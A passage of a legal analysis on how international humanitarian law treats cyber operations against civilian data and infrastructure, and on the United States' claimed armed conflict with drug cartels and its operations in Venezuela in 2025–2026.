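|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is an attack? | 6 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Are data objects? | 2 | 7 | 2 | 11 |

The expansive reading has more support on both questions, but most governments have not answered either. The European Union counts over 100 states with a published position, a much higher figure, because it includes states covered only by a joint African or European statement. A joint statement is weak evidence of what each member thinks. For example, France and the Czech Republic, both EU members, disagree about what an attack is.

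Some of the six restrictive positions are less clear than the count suggests. Britain requires effects the "same or similar" to those of a physical attack, and Australia requires an operation to reach "the same threshold", but neither specifies which effects matter. A bomb on a telephone exchange wrecks the equipment and cuts off calls. Code can cut off the calls without damaging the equipment, and it is unclear whether that would be enough under either position.

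New Zealand's text refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic call this restrictive because they take the loss to mean permanent and irreversible loss. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an online guide from the CCDCOE in Tallinn, lists New Zealand with the wider reading. Moving New Zealand would change the count on attack from six restrictive and twelve wider readings to five and thirteen.

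More states have issued positions or are working on them, according to a machine transcript of a UN debate on 22 July 2026, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). By then, Israel had filed a full position paper with the UN Secretariat, and Cuba had published one. Mauritius was waiting for final approval of its first, while Italy and Estonia were revising theirs. According to the news site ComplexDiscovery, the only NATO members still without a position were Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey.

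None of these announcements clearly changes the count. Israel's delegate told the meeting that data lack "a meaningful physical manifestation", which fits its existing view. Cuba's delegate argued that a cyber operation cannot be an "armed attack" because it lacks the physical features of a military one. That argument concerns the right of self-defence under the UN Charter and does not settle what Cuba would count as an attack once a war has started.

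### Israel and Denmark require physical harm

Israel's deputy attorney general set out the country's view of what counts as an attack in a speech published as *Israel's perspective on Key Legal and Practical Issues* (Schöndorf, 2020). He argued that the law has always tied attacks to physical violence. Armies have long jammed radios, spread propaganda and seized property without treating these acts as attacks, and he saw no new rule for computers. On this view, an operation that only impairs how infrastructure works is not an attack.

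He added an exception for foreseeable physical results. Cutting the power to a military airfield may be an attack if the army doing it expects an aircraft to crash as a result. Schmitt reports in the Lieber Institute article reviewing these disputes that no state disagrees with this. The exception covers many of the worst cases, such as shutting down a hospital's ventilators, but not the loss of everyone's pension records.

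On data, Schöndorf said that only tangible things are objects under current law. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, but he describes his reading of "attack" as consistent with the protocol, according to the text of the speech on UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national positions.

Denmark has joined the Protocol and reaches nearly the same result. Its military manual excludes "temporary inoperability" and gives the example of a digital "freeze" of a communications control system. Under the manual, data are generally not objects, but Denmark would still treat an operation against data as an attack if the operation could foreseeably harm people or physical things.

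### The expansive states do not share one rule

France was the first government to adopt the loss-of-functionality approach, in a 2019 document from its defence ministry. Under the document, an operation is an attack if equipment no longer provides its service, "whether temporarily or permanently, reversibly or not". But a temporary or reversible loss counts only if someone has to repair the system, replace a part, reinstall network software or take a similar step. A flood of traffic that blocks a website only until the flood stops is therefore not an attack.

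The French test lets commanders keep using brief disruption, and they can usually predict whether an operation will count as an attack. The test reflects civilian harm less well. Blocking a benefits office's website for a week is not an attack if the site then recovers by itself, but disabling one office computer is an attack if a technician has to reinstall its software.

France also distinguishes content data from process data. It protects content data, such as medical and bank records, because society now depends on them. It does not treat process data, which make a system run, as objects. Deleting process data usually stops the machine, however, and France may count that loss of functionality as an attack.

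Germany's 2021 paper counts a cyber operation as an attack if it harms electronic systems or the information they store, process or transmit, even without physical damage. Breaking into a network and copying its data is not enough. Under this wording, an army that alters a country's tax records carries out an attack even if every computer still works. The paper does not explain how serious the harm must be.

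Costa Rica went further in 2023, writing that disabling a computer or network counts as an attack even if the effect is temporary. It wrote that ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment to unlock them, could also be an attack. It lists medical, bank, social security and tax data among the civilian data that armies must protect. Another of its rules, quoted in CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, requires an attacker to identify military objectives at the lowest practical level, so one military server would not make a whole network a target.

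Costa Rica experienced such an operation in 2022, when a criminal gang's ransomware disrupted its finance ministry and other agencies and the president declared a national emergency. It also has no army, so an expansive rule does not limit its military options. France and Germany have military cyber forces, and their positions limit what those forces may do.

Ireland argued in 2023 that making an electricity, banking or communications network "dysfunctional" should count as an attack, given the purpose of the Geneva Conventions. Otherwise, it said, the main rules protecting civilians might not cover such an operation. This is a good reason to reject a test based only on physical harm, but it does not show where to draw the line, since the same purpose could support a ban on almost any inconvenience.

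Other states take narrower positions. Italy counts disruption to critical infrastructure as an attack, and Japan gives the example of disabling medical institutions. Pakistan is concerned with data that critical infrastructure needs. If an army blocked a bank's website for a day, Costa Rica would probably call it an attack, Italy might, and France would not. In the Lieber Institute article, Schmitt still groups these last three among the states that accept the loss-of-functionality approach in whole or in part.

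### The United States leaves room on both sides

The most detailed American statement is the cyber chapter of the Pentagon's law of war manual, *Law of War Chapter XVI Cyber Operations* (2015). It forbids cyber operations that would destroy the computers of a stock exchange, bank or university, unless they are military objectives. It treats an operation as less likely to be an attack if its effects are temporary or reversible. Its examples of operations that generally would not be attacks include defacing a government website, briefly disrupting communications and spreading propaganda.

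American forces may direct such lesser operations at civilians only when militarily necessary, and should not cause civilians unnecessary inconvenience. In a 2016 speech Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, added that even when an operation is not an attack, any destruction or seizure of enemy property must be imperatively demanded by the necessities of war.

These official sources do not show whether the United States would count a permanent loss of functionality without physical damage as an attack. The manual's attention to reversible effects suggests that the United States might, but the word "destroy" could also mean physical destruction. The sources also do not settle whether data are objects. *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* calls for a clearer and more current American position on the attack threshold and on the overlooked rules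 about destroying and seizing property. Without one, American lawyers can adapt their answer to each operation, which makes evasion harder for outsiders to detect.

### Malware in two data centres

Biggio and Kastelic test the readings on a hypothetical operation during an international armed conflict. Soldiers plan to infect a power grid's control system with wiper malware, which deletes data. The grid supplies a data centre that runs simulations of weapons and battles for the military, and another that holds civilian applications and social security records.

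In the first version, the planners expect the malware to wreck the power equipment inside both centres and start fires. This counts as an attack under either reading, so the planners must first show that the grid is a military objective, for instance because it powers the military centre. Biggio and Kastelic leave out this step. In the second version, the planners expect the same malware to delete data without damaging anything physical.

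| | Fires: restrictive | Fires: expansive | Data deleted: restrictive | Data deleted: expansive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an attack? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| What can be a military objective? | Buildings and machines | Also military data and applications | The rules on attack do not apply | Buildings, machines, military data and applications |
| What harm to civilians must the planners weigh? | Deaths, injuries and physical damage | Also the loss of civilian data | None under the proportionality rule | Mainly the loss of civilian data |
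| What precautions must they take? | Reduce physical harm | Also reduce the loss of civilian data | Only the general duty of care | Reduce the loss of civilian data, or choose another target |

Suppose the fires would probably kill one night guard and destroy two million pension records that have no backup. On the restrictive reading, the planners weigh the guard's life and the damage to the civilian building against the military advantage. The records count only if their loss would foreseeably injure or kill somebody. On the expansive reading, the records also count, and their loss could make the attack unlawful.

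In the second version nobody dies and the buildings survive, so the planners have nothing to weigh under the restrictive reading. Under the expansive reading, they may delete the simulations but may not target the pension records. Malware that spreads uncontrollably through both centres would be indiscriminate, so they would need a tool they can direct at the simulations.

Biggio and Kastelic add that an attacker may have to delete the simulation files rather than burn down the building, because Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires choosing the least dangerous of several equally useful targets. That rule applies if data are objects, since the files and the building are then separate possible targets. A state that does not treat data as objects can reach the same result through the duty to choose the least harmful means, because burning down the building with a guard inside is hard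 to justify if deleting the files would work as well.

Biggio and Kastelic overstate one consequence of the expansive reading. They write that deliberately attacking civilian data, or destroying a disproportionate amount of it, would be a grave breach, the most serious class of violation. Under Article 85(3) of the Protocol, unlawful attacks of these kinds are grave breaches only if they cause death or serious injury. Wiping pension records without hurting anyone could break the targeting rules and perhaps be a war crime under other law, but it would not be a grave breach under Article 85(3).

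The second version may also count as an attack regardless of the status of data. If the malware leaves the grid's control system unusable until engineers reinstall it, France would call the operation an attack on the grid.

### The rules for operations that are not attacks

Biggio and Kastelic are inconsistent about whether the principle of distinction still applies when an operation is not an attack. They first write that soldiers may direct military operations of any kind only against military objectives, but when they discuss the deleted data, they write that under the restrictive reading the planners are not bound by the rules on distinction at all.

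The text of the Protocol supports the first statement. Article 48, on which Harrison Dinniss relied, covers "operations" and applies "at all times". The more specific rules on targets and proportionality use "attacks", so the drafters seem to have chosen between the two terms.

The ICRC's 1987 Commentary says that "operations" in Article 48 means military operations that involve violence, so a state that favors a narrow reading can argue that deleting files falls outside the article. But the Commentary draws this line to exclude ideological, political and religious campaigns. In the same passage, it defines military operations as all movements and acts of armed forces that relate to hostilities. When soldiers wipe servers to weaken the enemy, their acts fit that definition much better than a political campaign does.

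For states that have joined the Protocol, the better view is that Article 48 still requires the planners to direct the malware at a military objective, even if the operation is not an attack. This gives civilians only limited help, because the article does not require the planners to weigh the harm to the civilian data centre or to warn anyone. And since it protects civilians and civilian objects, a state that does not count data as an object will apply it to the servers but not to the files on them.

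Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, so Article 48 does not bind them as a treaty rule. According to the ICRC's 2005 study, customary law requires the parties to distinguish between civilian objects and military objectives at all times, but it limits only "attacks" to military objectives. This makes it easier for a state outside the Protocol to argue that it may disrupt a civilian system through an operation short of attack.

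Article 57(1) of the Protocol separately requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations, and the ICRC considers this duty customary too. In the second scenario, the planners should at least find out what else the grid powers and try to stop the malware from spreading. But the duty does not set a level of harm at which they must call off the operation. A commander who asked about the civilian centre and then went ahead might therefore not breach it, though never asking probably would be a breach.

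Special protections, such as those for medical services, also still apply. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that under Israel's view, disabling infrastructure that serves medical purposes could still violate IHL. Article 54 of the Protocol forbids an army to "render useless" food supplies, drinking water installations and similar necessities to deny them to civilians. Shutting down a water plant by computer for that purpose would break the rule even if the pumps were undamaged. *Twenty years on*, by ICRC lawyers Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020), discusses these protections and the other rules that cover more than attacks.

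The older rule on enemy property, which Egan mentioned, could fill part of the gap. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an army to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. If data are property, an army would need a strong military reason to wipe a bank's records. But governments have said little about whether the rule covers data, and the dispute over whether data are an "object" could recur over whether they are "property".

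### Viasat and later operations

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They got into the network's management system and sent commands that overwrote data in the memory of tens of thousands of modems. Ukraine's military used the network. Civilians' modems in several other European countries also stopped working, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept producing power.

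Viasat said the modems could no longer reach the network but were not permanently unusable. It shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get customers back online. Israel would probably not call the hack an attack unless the hackers could have expected it to cause physical harm. France would, because customers could not get back online without a repair or a new modem. Those who count a loss of function as an attack only if fixing it requires new parts would have to decide whether it matters that Viasat replaced modems it might have been able to restore.

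Even if the hack was an attack, it may have been lawful under IHL, because a network that carries military communications can be a military objective. The hackers would then have had to weigh the disruption to civilians against the advantage of silencing Ukrainian units at the start of an invasion. They had this duty only if the hack counted as an attack. IHL already applied, because Russia and Ukraine had been in an international armed conflict since 2014.

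In May 2022 the European Union, Britain, the United States and others blamed Russia for the operation. The EU complained of "indiscriminate" outages but did not say whether it meant the word in its IHL sense, and its statement did not describe the operation as an attack under the Protocol. The governments missed the chance to show how their published positions would apply to a well-documented case.

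Two later operations against Ukraine destroyed or blocked civilian data more directly. In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million subscribers lost service, some for days. A senior Ukrainian security official blamed Russian military intelligence and said the operation had little effect on the armed forces. If he was right, the military advantage was slight. That makes the case against the operation stronger than in Viasat, but only for those who consider wiping servers an attack under the laws of war.

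In December 2024 a cyber operation that Ukraine attributed to Russia shut down the justice ministry's registers of births, marriages, property and companies. The ministry took weeks to restore them, during which people could not complete some property sales or register some family events. On the restrictive reading this was probably not an attack, because it caused no physical damage. It closely resembles the cases that worried the Tallinn minority, although officials said they had recovered the data.

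During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, the group Predatory Sparrow claimed to have destroyed the data of Iran's Bank Sepah, and customers reported losing access to their accounts. Researchers and journalists have linked the group to Israel, which has not acknowledged any role. The group said the bank financed Iran's armed forces. It would not have needed this justification if it thought the targeting rules did not cover data, though the justification also works as publicity.

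According to Biggio and Kastelic, few recorded cyber operations have caused physical harm, while economic harm and the loss of essential services are far more common. The restrictive reading therefore leaves most actual cyber operations outside the rules on attack. That is a strong practical argument against the reading, but it does not prove that the law has changed. A new customary rule forms only when states act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, and the states behind these operations have mostly denied them. Other governments' silence does not show consent either, as Brazil's delegate pointed out in the July 2026 debate.

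Reuters reported in June 2024 that prosecutors at the International Criminal Court were investigating cyber operations against Ukrainian civilian infrastructure as possible war crimes. The court's judges may therefore have to decide, in an actual case, what counts as an attack before states agree on the answer.

### Is the restrictive reading sincere?

A government that wants to disrupt an enemy's banks and broadcasters has a reason to adopt the restrictive reading, but that motive alone does not make the reading classification gaming. Israel and Denmark published their views in general terms, and both views have a basis in the ordinary meaning of "violence" and "object". Both governments would also have to accept that an enemy who wipes their citizens' pension records has not carried out an unlawful attack.

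Psychological operations strengthen the case against the expansive reading. Armies have long tried to demoralise enemy populations, and Schmitt warns in the Lieber Institute article that this reading would prohibit many cyber operations with the same aim, including those against an enemy state's media. Governments that object on this ground are defending a practice they consider lawful, not inventing a loophole.

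The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the expansive reading does not stop an army from sending messages to enemy civilians or publishing its own videos. It affects operations that disable a civilian broadcaster or alter its files. In April 1999 NATO bombed Serbian state television in Belgrade, killed sixteen people, and defended the bombing by calling the station part of the enemy's command network. If the station was a military objective, taking it off the air by computer would also be lawful under the expansive reading, and much safer for the people inside. If it was not, a cyber operation would avoid the deaths but still silence a civilian service.

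Israel's July 2026 statement deserves more suspicion. Its delegate warned against presuming that rules from the physical world apply in the same way to cyber operations, yet Israel relies on the physical meaning of "object" to exclude data. Both arguments leave fewer rules for cyber operations. Israel could answer that it consistently refuses to extend the law without supporting state practice, which is a respectable legal method, but that answer would be more convincing if the method sometimes limited Israel's own forces.

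The evidence so far is consistent with governments sincerely believing a reading of the law that also suits them. A government would give evidence of bad faith if it denied that wiping an enemy bank's data was an attack, then condemned the same operation against its own banks as an unlawful attack on civilian objects. A secret legal opinion that adopted the restrictive reading in order to approve a planned operation would be stronger evidence, but no such opinion is public.

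### Schmitt's two proposals

Schmitt proposes that states respond to the stalemate by promising restraint as a matter of policy, whatever they think the law requires. The disagreement also causes problems within coalitions, where a French officer may have to refuse a task that a Danish colleague considers lawful.

He first proposes that states refrain from cyber operations that would interfere with essential civilian functions. He suggests covering social services for poor, elderly and disabled people, schooling, and the integrity of civilians' financial data. The policy would protect the service itself, whether an operation broke a server, deleted a file or blocked a connection. In the data-centre example, a restrictive state that had adopted this policy would have to leave the social security records alone.

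This is the better of the two proposals because a commander can follow it without deciding what an object is. Its weakness is that each state would draw up its own list. Schmitt would leave out services that even indirectly help the enemy's war effort or staying power, such as broadcasts that support the government. A state could stretch that exclusion to cover tax collection or railways, leaving little on the list.

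The second proposal would apply to operations that a state does not consider attacks. States would not carry them out if the expected concrete harm to civilians was excessive compared with the concrete benefit for the conflict. All concrete harm to civilians would count, including a day without access to their bank accounts. "Excessive" would mean a significant imbalance, so a slight excess of harm over benefit would not stop an operation.

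But Schmitt also widens what counts as a benefit. The ordinary proportionality rule accepts only a "concrete and direct military advantage", while his policy would also accept indirect and strategic benefits. Suppose an army scrambles civilian train data to create chaos and turn the public against the war. The civilians' distress is the harm, but it is also how the army hopes to gain its benefit, so a planner could count worse chaos as both more harm and more benefit. The proposal would work better if it excluded benefits that come from making civilians suffer.

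A policy is also easier to drop than a rule of law, as the 2017 changes to American rules on drone strikes showed. It would do little to create a binding rule, because states that follow it would be saying openly that the law does not require them to. Schmitt presents both ideas only as a starting point for discussion. They would still protect civilians in the meantime, and governments that say their restrictive reading is based on the law, not on a wish for freedom of action, could adopt the first one without giving up much.

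### The Red Cross conference and the United Nations

In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where states party to the Geneva Conventions meet with the ICRC and national societies, adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from the effects of digital operations in war. The resolution has political weight because these states take part in the conference, but it does not bind them. It also did not settle the status of civilian data or whether disruption without physical damage is an attack. ICRC's *International humanitarian law and policy* still lists both as questions that need clarification.

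The UN talks have made less progress since the expert group's 2021 report. The working group that followed met until July 2025. In its final report, the group noted that more states had given their views on IHL, but it did not adopt explicit language on the subject. Switzerland and 32 other states later called this omission "especially regrettable".

A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, replaced it and held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026. Switzerland, speaking for those 33 states, proposed IHL as one of five priorities and asked for discussions of realistic cases involving hospitals, water systems and energy networks. The group includes France, Germany and Ireland, but also the Czech Republic, which takes a restrictive view of what counts as an attack. These states could agree on a joint text because it left open how to define an attack.

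Several governments still disagree about whether IHL applies fully and automatically in cyberspace. Cuba repeated its objection that applying IHL automatically would militarise cyberspace. China called for greater prudence and pointed out that technology companies' part in conflicts makes civilians harder to distinguish from combatants. Russia wants a new treaty and doubts that existing law applies fully and automatically. Mexico, Ireland and others answered that applying IHL does not make war in cyberspace legitimate. Brazil added that IHL applies to an armed conflict whatever the parties call it.

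China's point about technology companies is fair, but it is a reason to work out how the rules apply rather than to delay applying them. A treaty could settle the definitions more firmly than any national position, but negotiating one could take years. Russia, which other governments hold responsible for some of the most damaging recent operations, would also help to write it.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* identifies the Mechanism's consensus rule as the main obstacle to progress, because it lets any state block a text. States can also object to outside experts taking part, without giving reasons, and their objections have already kept out 50 of the 92 organisations that applied. The Mechanism is permanent, so it lacks the deadline that pushed delegates in the old working group to compromise. It will next review its working methods in the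 fifth year of its cycle.

Its two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. They are informal and cannot settle the law, but one could take a case such as Viasat or the Ukrainian registers and ask each government whether the operation was an attack, and why. A government that answered would find it harder to take the opposite view when its own forces did the same thing.

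## The United States' claimed armed conflict with drug cartels, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the United States claimed to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and its forces began using strikes to kill suspected smugglers whom they would previously have arrested. For decades the Coast Guard had ordered suspicious boats to stop, fired warning shots and, if necessary, disabled their engines. It still does so alongside the strikes, according to *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a study for the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group that wants the strikes to end.

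### From the first strike to the notice to Congress

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the State Department to start listing cartels as terrorist organisations. On 25 July he signed a secret directive allowing the military to use force against 24 groups. On 2 September American forces destroyed a speedboat between Venezuela and Trinidad and killed all eleven people aboard. Trump said they belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Just Security's *Striking Drug Cartels Under the Jus ad Bellum* links the gang to drug trafficking, extortion and violent assaults.

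Two days later Trump wrote to Congress that he had acted in self-defence because some governments in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. On 5 September the Office of Legal Counsel, which had written the 2002 opinion on al-Qaeda, signed a secret opinion on the strikes. A notice that reached Congress around the start of October went further, saying the President had determined that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict (NIAC) with the cartels and calling the dead "unlawful combatants". Chatham House's *Attacks on ‘drug boats’ are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025) objects that the administration was invoking the law of armed conflict only to deny the supposed terrorists its protection.

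By September 2026 the United States had struck at least 68 vessels and killed at least 223 people, according to *United States*, a joint statement by independent UN experts (Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues, 2026). On 30 November 2026 American forces killed six people on a boat in the Caribbean, bringing the total to at least 246, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The military published a video of the explosion but no evidence that the boat carried drugs. Counts differ slightly, and the command in charge has told the Pentagon's inspector general that it cannot release a full list.

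### The government's case

Members of Congress and their staff were able to read the opinion in mid-November 2025, according to ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, a page by the American Civil Liberties Union. The public knows it only through officials who have spoken to reporters. They describe an argument with roughly these steps:

1. The cartels use armed violence against American allies such as Mexico and Colombia, so the United States may act in collective self-defence. Raw Story's *DOJ memo clashes with Trump’s public story on cartel boat strikes* relays this from the *Guardian*.
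2. The violence amounts to a NIAC between the United States and the listed groups.
3. Drug sales pay for the violence, so the cargo is a military objective, as The Intercept (2025) reports.
4. Anyone who dies aboard is an enemy casualty or, if a civilian, collateral damage. Personnel who carry out the strikes are therefore immune from prosecution.

The third step has some precedent. The United States has long held that an enemy's sources of revenue can be military objectives, and in 2017 it bombed drug laboratories in Afghanistan that financed the Taliban. But it was already fighting the Taliban, so the precedent supports the third step only if the second is correct.

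Secretary of State Marco Rubio also made a practical argument for the strikes, saying after the first one that interdiction did not work because cartels plan on losing about 2 percent of their cargo. Overdoses kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but most of those deaths involve fentanyl, which traffickers make in Mexico and usually bring in by land. South American smuggling boats mainly carry cocaine.

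Some lawyers defend the strikes. An essay in American Affairs calls them a lawful use of the President's powers and "entirely consistent with the international law of self-defense". An article in War on the Rocks rejects the claim of wartime authority but notes that at least two commentators on international law accept that trafficking can be an "armed attack". These defences mainly concern whether the United States may use force at all. Even if they are right, they do not establish that an armed conflict exists under international humanitarian law (IHL).

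The self-defence argument also faces a difficulty under *Nicaragua v. United States*, in which the International Court of Justice required a victim state to declare itself under attack and ask for help. Neither Mexico nor Colombia asked for these strikes, and Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, called them murder.

### Who fought back, and under whose command

Under the Pentagon's own law of war manual, a non-international armed conflict requires organised parties and sufficiently intense fighting, as Just Security points out. The government therefore cannot easily argue that these two tests, set out in *Tadić*, do not apply to it.

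Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, applied both tests in *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations* (2026), a submission to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. He found almost none of the usual indicators of intensity. The groups had not fought battles with American forces, besieged towns or driven civilians from a combat zone. He thought the question of intensity did not even arise, because the groups were not using military violence against the United States. He also rejected counting overdose deaths toward intensity, since they depend on later decisions by dealers and users.

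The ICRC counts one-sided violence towards intensity, and the government could cite this in reply. American forces have now carried out about seventy strikes, which is a lot of violence, but none of it had happened when they fired on the first boat. If a state's own strikes were enough to create an armed conflict, a government could gain permission to kill by killing enough people. The ICRC's position makes sense where an organised group is being bombarded and cannot fight back, but it still requires an organised group.

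It is hard to say which group that would be, because the list of 24 groups is secret. The government cannot treat them as one enemy unless they coordinate, and it has published no evidence that they do. Saul found that Tren de Aragua and the other groups he understood to be possible targets lacked a military command, military training, control of territory, and the ability to negotiate a ceasefire as one body. His finding seems right for Tren de Aragua, but it is too sweeping for the whole list if the list includes Colombian guerrillas, as is likely.

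The American side's best example is a boat that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October 2025 belonged to the National Liberation Army (ELN). The ELN is an organised guerrilla force, but its decades-long conflict is with the Colombian state. The United States could become a party to that conflict by joining the Colombian army's campaign, but Colombia's government was condemning the strikes, and the ELN was not waging a campaign against American forces.

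The opinion reportedly claims that cartels sell drugs to pay for a war, while Isacson and Walsh argue that most cartels use violence to make money. This disagreement matters less than either side suggests, because a group's motives do not determine whether an armed conflict exists. Saul accepts that a profit-seeking gang can in principle be a party to one. Motive matters mainly for deciding whether cocaine could be a military objective.

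In their September 2026 statement, Saul and colleagues concluded that no armed conflict exists because "there is no military combat between two sides". Law-enforcement rules therefore govern the strikes. Rubio has indicated that American forces could have intercepted the first boat instead of striking it. Later that month, in *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea*, Saul (2026) called the strikes serial extrajudicial killings and said they might be crimes against humanity, which, unlike war crimes, do not require an armed conflict.

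### If there were a conflict

The strikes would raise serious problems even if the government were right that an armed conflict exists. Isacson and Walsh cite press reports that the targeting order does not require commanders to identify anyone aboard, only to have "reasonable certainty" that the adult men belong to or are affiliated with a listed group. Under IHL, a man paid to steer a boat is not a fighter merely because a cartel hired him, and soldiers in doubt must treat him as a civilian. Saul argues that carrying drugs is not direct participation in hostilities, because it causes no direct military harm.

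The theory that the cocaine is the real target also fits poorly with Senator Tim Kaine's statement in June 2026 that evidence of drugs aboard was not among the three secret criteria for a strike. About one in five of the suspected smuggling boats that the Coast Guard stopped in 2024 and 2025 carried no contraband. Rubio told the Senate that a legal officer reviews every strike, according to the International Bar Association's *legal cases brought as attacks on alleged drug smuggling boats continue*, but a review helps little if the criteria are too loose.

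Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* recounts that American forces fired again 41 minutes after the first strike, killing its two survivors as they clung to the wreckage. The Pentagon and several Republican members of Congress have argued that the two might still have been in the fight. But Common Article 3 in the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to a non-international armed conflict to collect and care for the shipwrecked, and people clinging to a wreck are out of the fight unless they do something hostile. The second strike was therefore a war crime if there was an armed conflict, as the government claims, and an unlawful killing if there was not.

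American forces later rescued three survivors of other strikes and handed them to other countries. None has faced charges. Officials reportedly wanted to avoid having to produce evidence in court. Representative Adam Smith said he told Pentagon briefers that apparently "you need less evidence to kill somebody than you do to hold them". IHL does not require a state to detain enemy fighters, so the releases were not unlawful, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that these men were dangerous enough to kill on sight.

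### An armed conflict without "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities" to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. For the boat strikes, that period ended on 3 November 2025. Shortly before then, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told Congress that the strikes were not hostilities. An unnamed official said that the term covers operations that put American service members in danger, and that the boats' crews could not shoot back at drones and aircraft.

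The Obama administration had made a similar argument about Libya in 2011, when American aircraft kept taking part in a NATO bombing campaign past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" because the mission, the risk to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department reportedly disagreed with him. Nobody seriously doubted that the bombing was part of an armed conflict under international humanitarian law.

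The two claims are compatible. The laws of war bind the parties when there is an "armed conflict", while "hostilities" is a term in an American statute about the powers of Congress. A president could accept IHL duties towards the people affected by an operation and still argue that it was too small, or too safe for Americans, to need a vote in Congress.

Congress, however, seems to have intended "hostilities" to include every armed conflict. A 1973 House committee report explains that the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they thought "hostilities" was somewhat broader.

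The claims also depend on contradictory views of the facts. A non-international armed conflict requires protracted violence by an organised enemy, but according to Gaiser, the War Powers Resolution does not cover the strikes because that enemy cannot endanger American forces. The secret opinion reportedly deepens the contradiction by arguing that the President did not need Congress's approval because the operation was not prolonged in scope, nature or duration. In Libya, the government's forces were fighting rebels and had air defences, so the existence of a conflict did not depend on how much danger American pilots faced. The claimed conflict with the cartels has very little basis without fire from the boats.

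In a March 2026 report to Congress, the Pentagon added another argument. It conceded that lawmakers had not authorised the strikes, but relied on a "national emergency created by attack upon the United States", according to JURIST's *UN experts demand an end to unlawful killings by the US* (2026). It cited Trump's January 2025 order, which had described the cartels' activities as "insurgency and asymmetric warfare". The phrase about a national emergency comes from the War Powers Resolution, which lists the circumstances in which a president may send forces into hostilities. The government was now relying on an exception for hostilities after denying that there were any, though lawyers often argue in the alternative.

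Congress has not ordered an end to the strikes. On 8 October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to end them, and on 17 December the House rejected another, both almost entirely on party lines.

### Venezuela in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed military sites in and around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. The fighting killed dozens of people, including Cuban officers who were guarding Maduro. The administration described the operation as law enforcement with military support.

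That label does not affect whether Common Article 2 applies. American troops fought another state's armed forces on its territory without its consent, so in the ICRC's view this was an international armed conflict (IAC), however short. The classification is more debatable under the International Law Association's test because the fighting lasted only a few hours, but bombarding a capital is much more serious than a border clash.

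Saul argues that Maduro was entitled to prisoner-of-war status because he was the operational commander of Venezuela's armed forces. That status is less certain than the existence of the conflict, since many presidents are commanders-in-chief without being soldiers. If his status was in doubt, Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention required a tribunal to decide it. If he was a civilian, the Fourth Geneva Convention protected him.

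Prisoner-of-war status would not have stopped Maduro's prosecution. The United States invaded Panama in 1989 and captured its military ruler, Manuel Noriega. An American court convicted him of drug offences and later recognised him as a prisoner of war, which affected the conditions of his imprisonment but did not free him. Accepting that Maduro's capture was part of an international armed conflict would therefore have done the government little harm in court. It would have been more awkward politically, because the government would have been admitting to a war with Venezuela that Congress had not approved.

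The administration had already begun seizing tankers that carried Venezuelan oil. In December 2025, Trump announced a "blockade", which exaggerated a measure that covered only sanctioned tankers. Other officials preferred "quarantine". One tanker that American forces seized that month, the *Skipper*, was reportedly flying a false flag. Any state may board a ship without nationality, though lawyers dispute whether it may also keep the cargo. Stopping one such ship need not start an armed conflict, but whatever officials call it, using warships to cut off most of a country's oil exports is much closer to interstate force.

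In June 2026 an American bombing inside Venezuela killed a leader of Tren de Aragua. Just Security had pointed out the previous October that attacking a cartel on another state's territory raises legal questions that a strike in international waters does not. On the ICRC's view, the bombing was a use of force against Venezuela as well as the cartel, unless the Venezuelan government had consented.

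The government's labels for these operations look like this side by side:

| Operation | Government's label | What the label allows | What the alternative would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat strikes, under IHL | NIAC | Killing without warning | Stopping the boats and arresting the crews |
| Boat strikes, under the War Powers Resolution | Not "hostilities" | Continuing after 60 days | Approval by Congress |
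| Seizure of Maduro | Law enforcement | Treating him as an ordinary defendant | The protections of the Geneva Conventions |
| Stopping tankers | Quarantine or sanctions enforcement | Seizing particular ships in peacetime | Under a blockade, letting relief through to civilians short of food |

The government called unarmed smuggling a war and the bombing of a capital an arrest, and each label gave it more freedom than the alternative. Different bodies of law can justify different labels, as they do for "hostilities", but here the label under IHL also changed in a direction that the facts do not support. In the second strike on 2 September, American forces used the wartime permission to kill but ignored the wartime duty to rescue, which is further evidence of classification gaming.

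Officials had probably settled on the legal argument before the first strike, even though the Office of Legal Counsel signed its opinion three days after it. A small group of government lawyers had met on 21 July, and Trump signed his directive that month.

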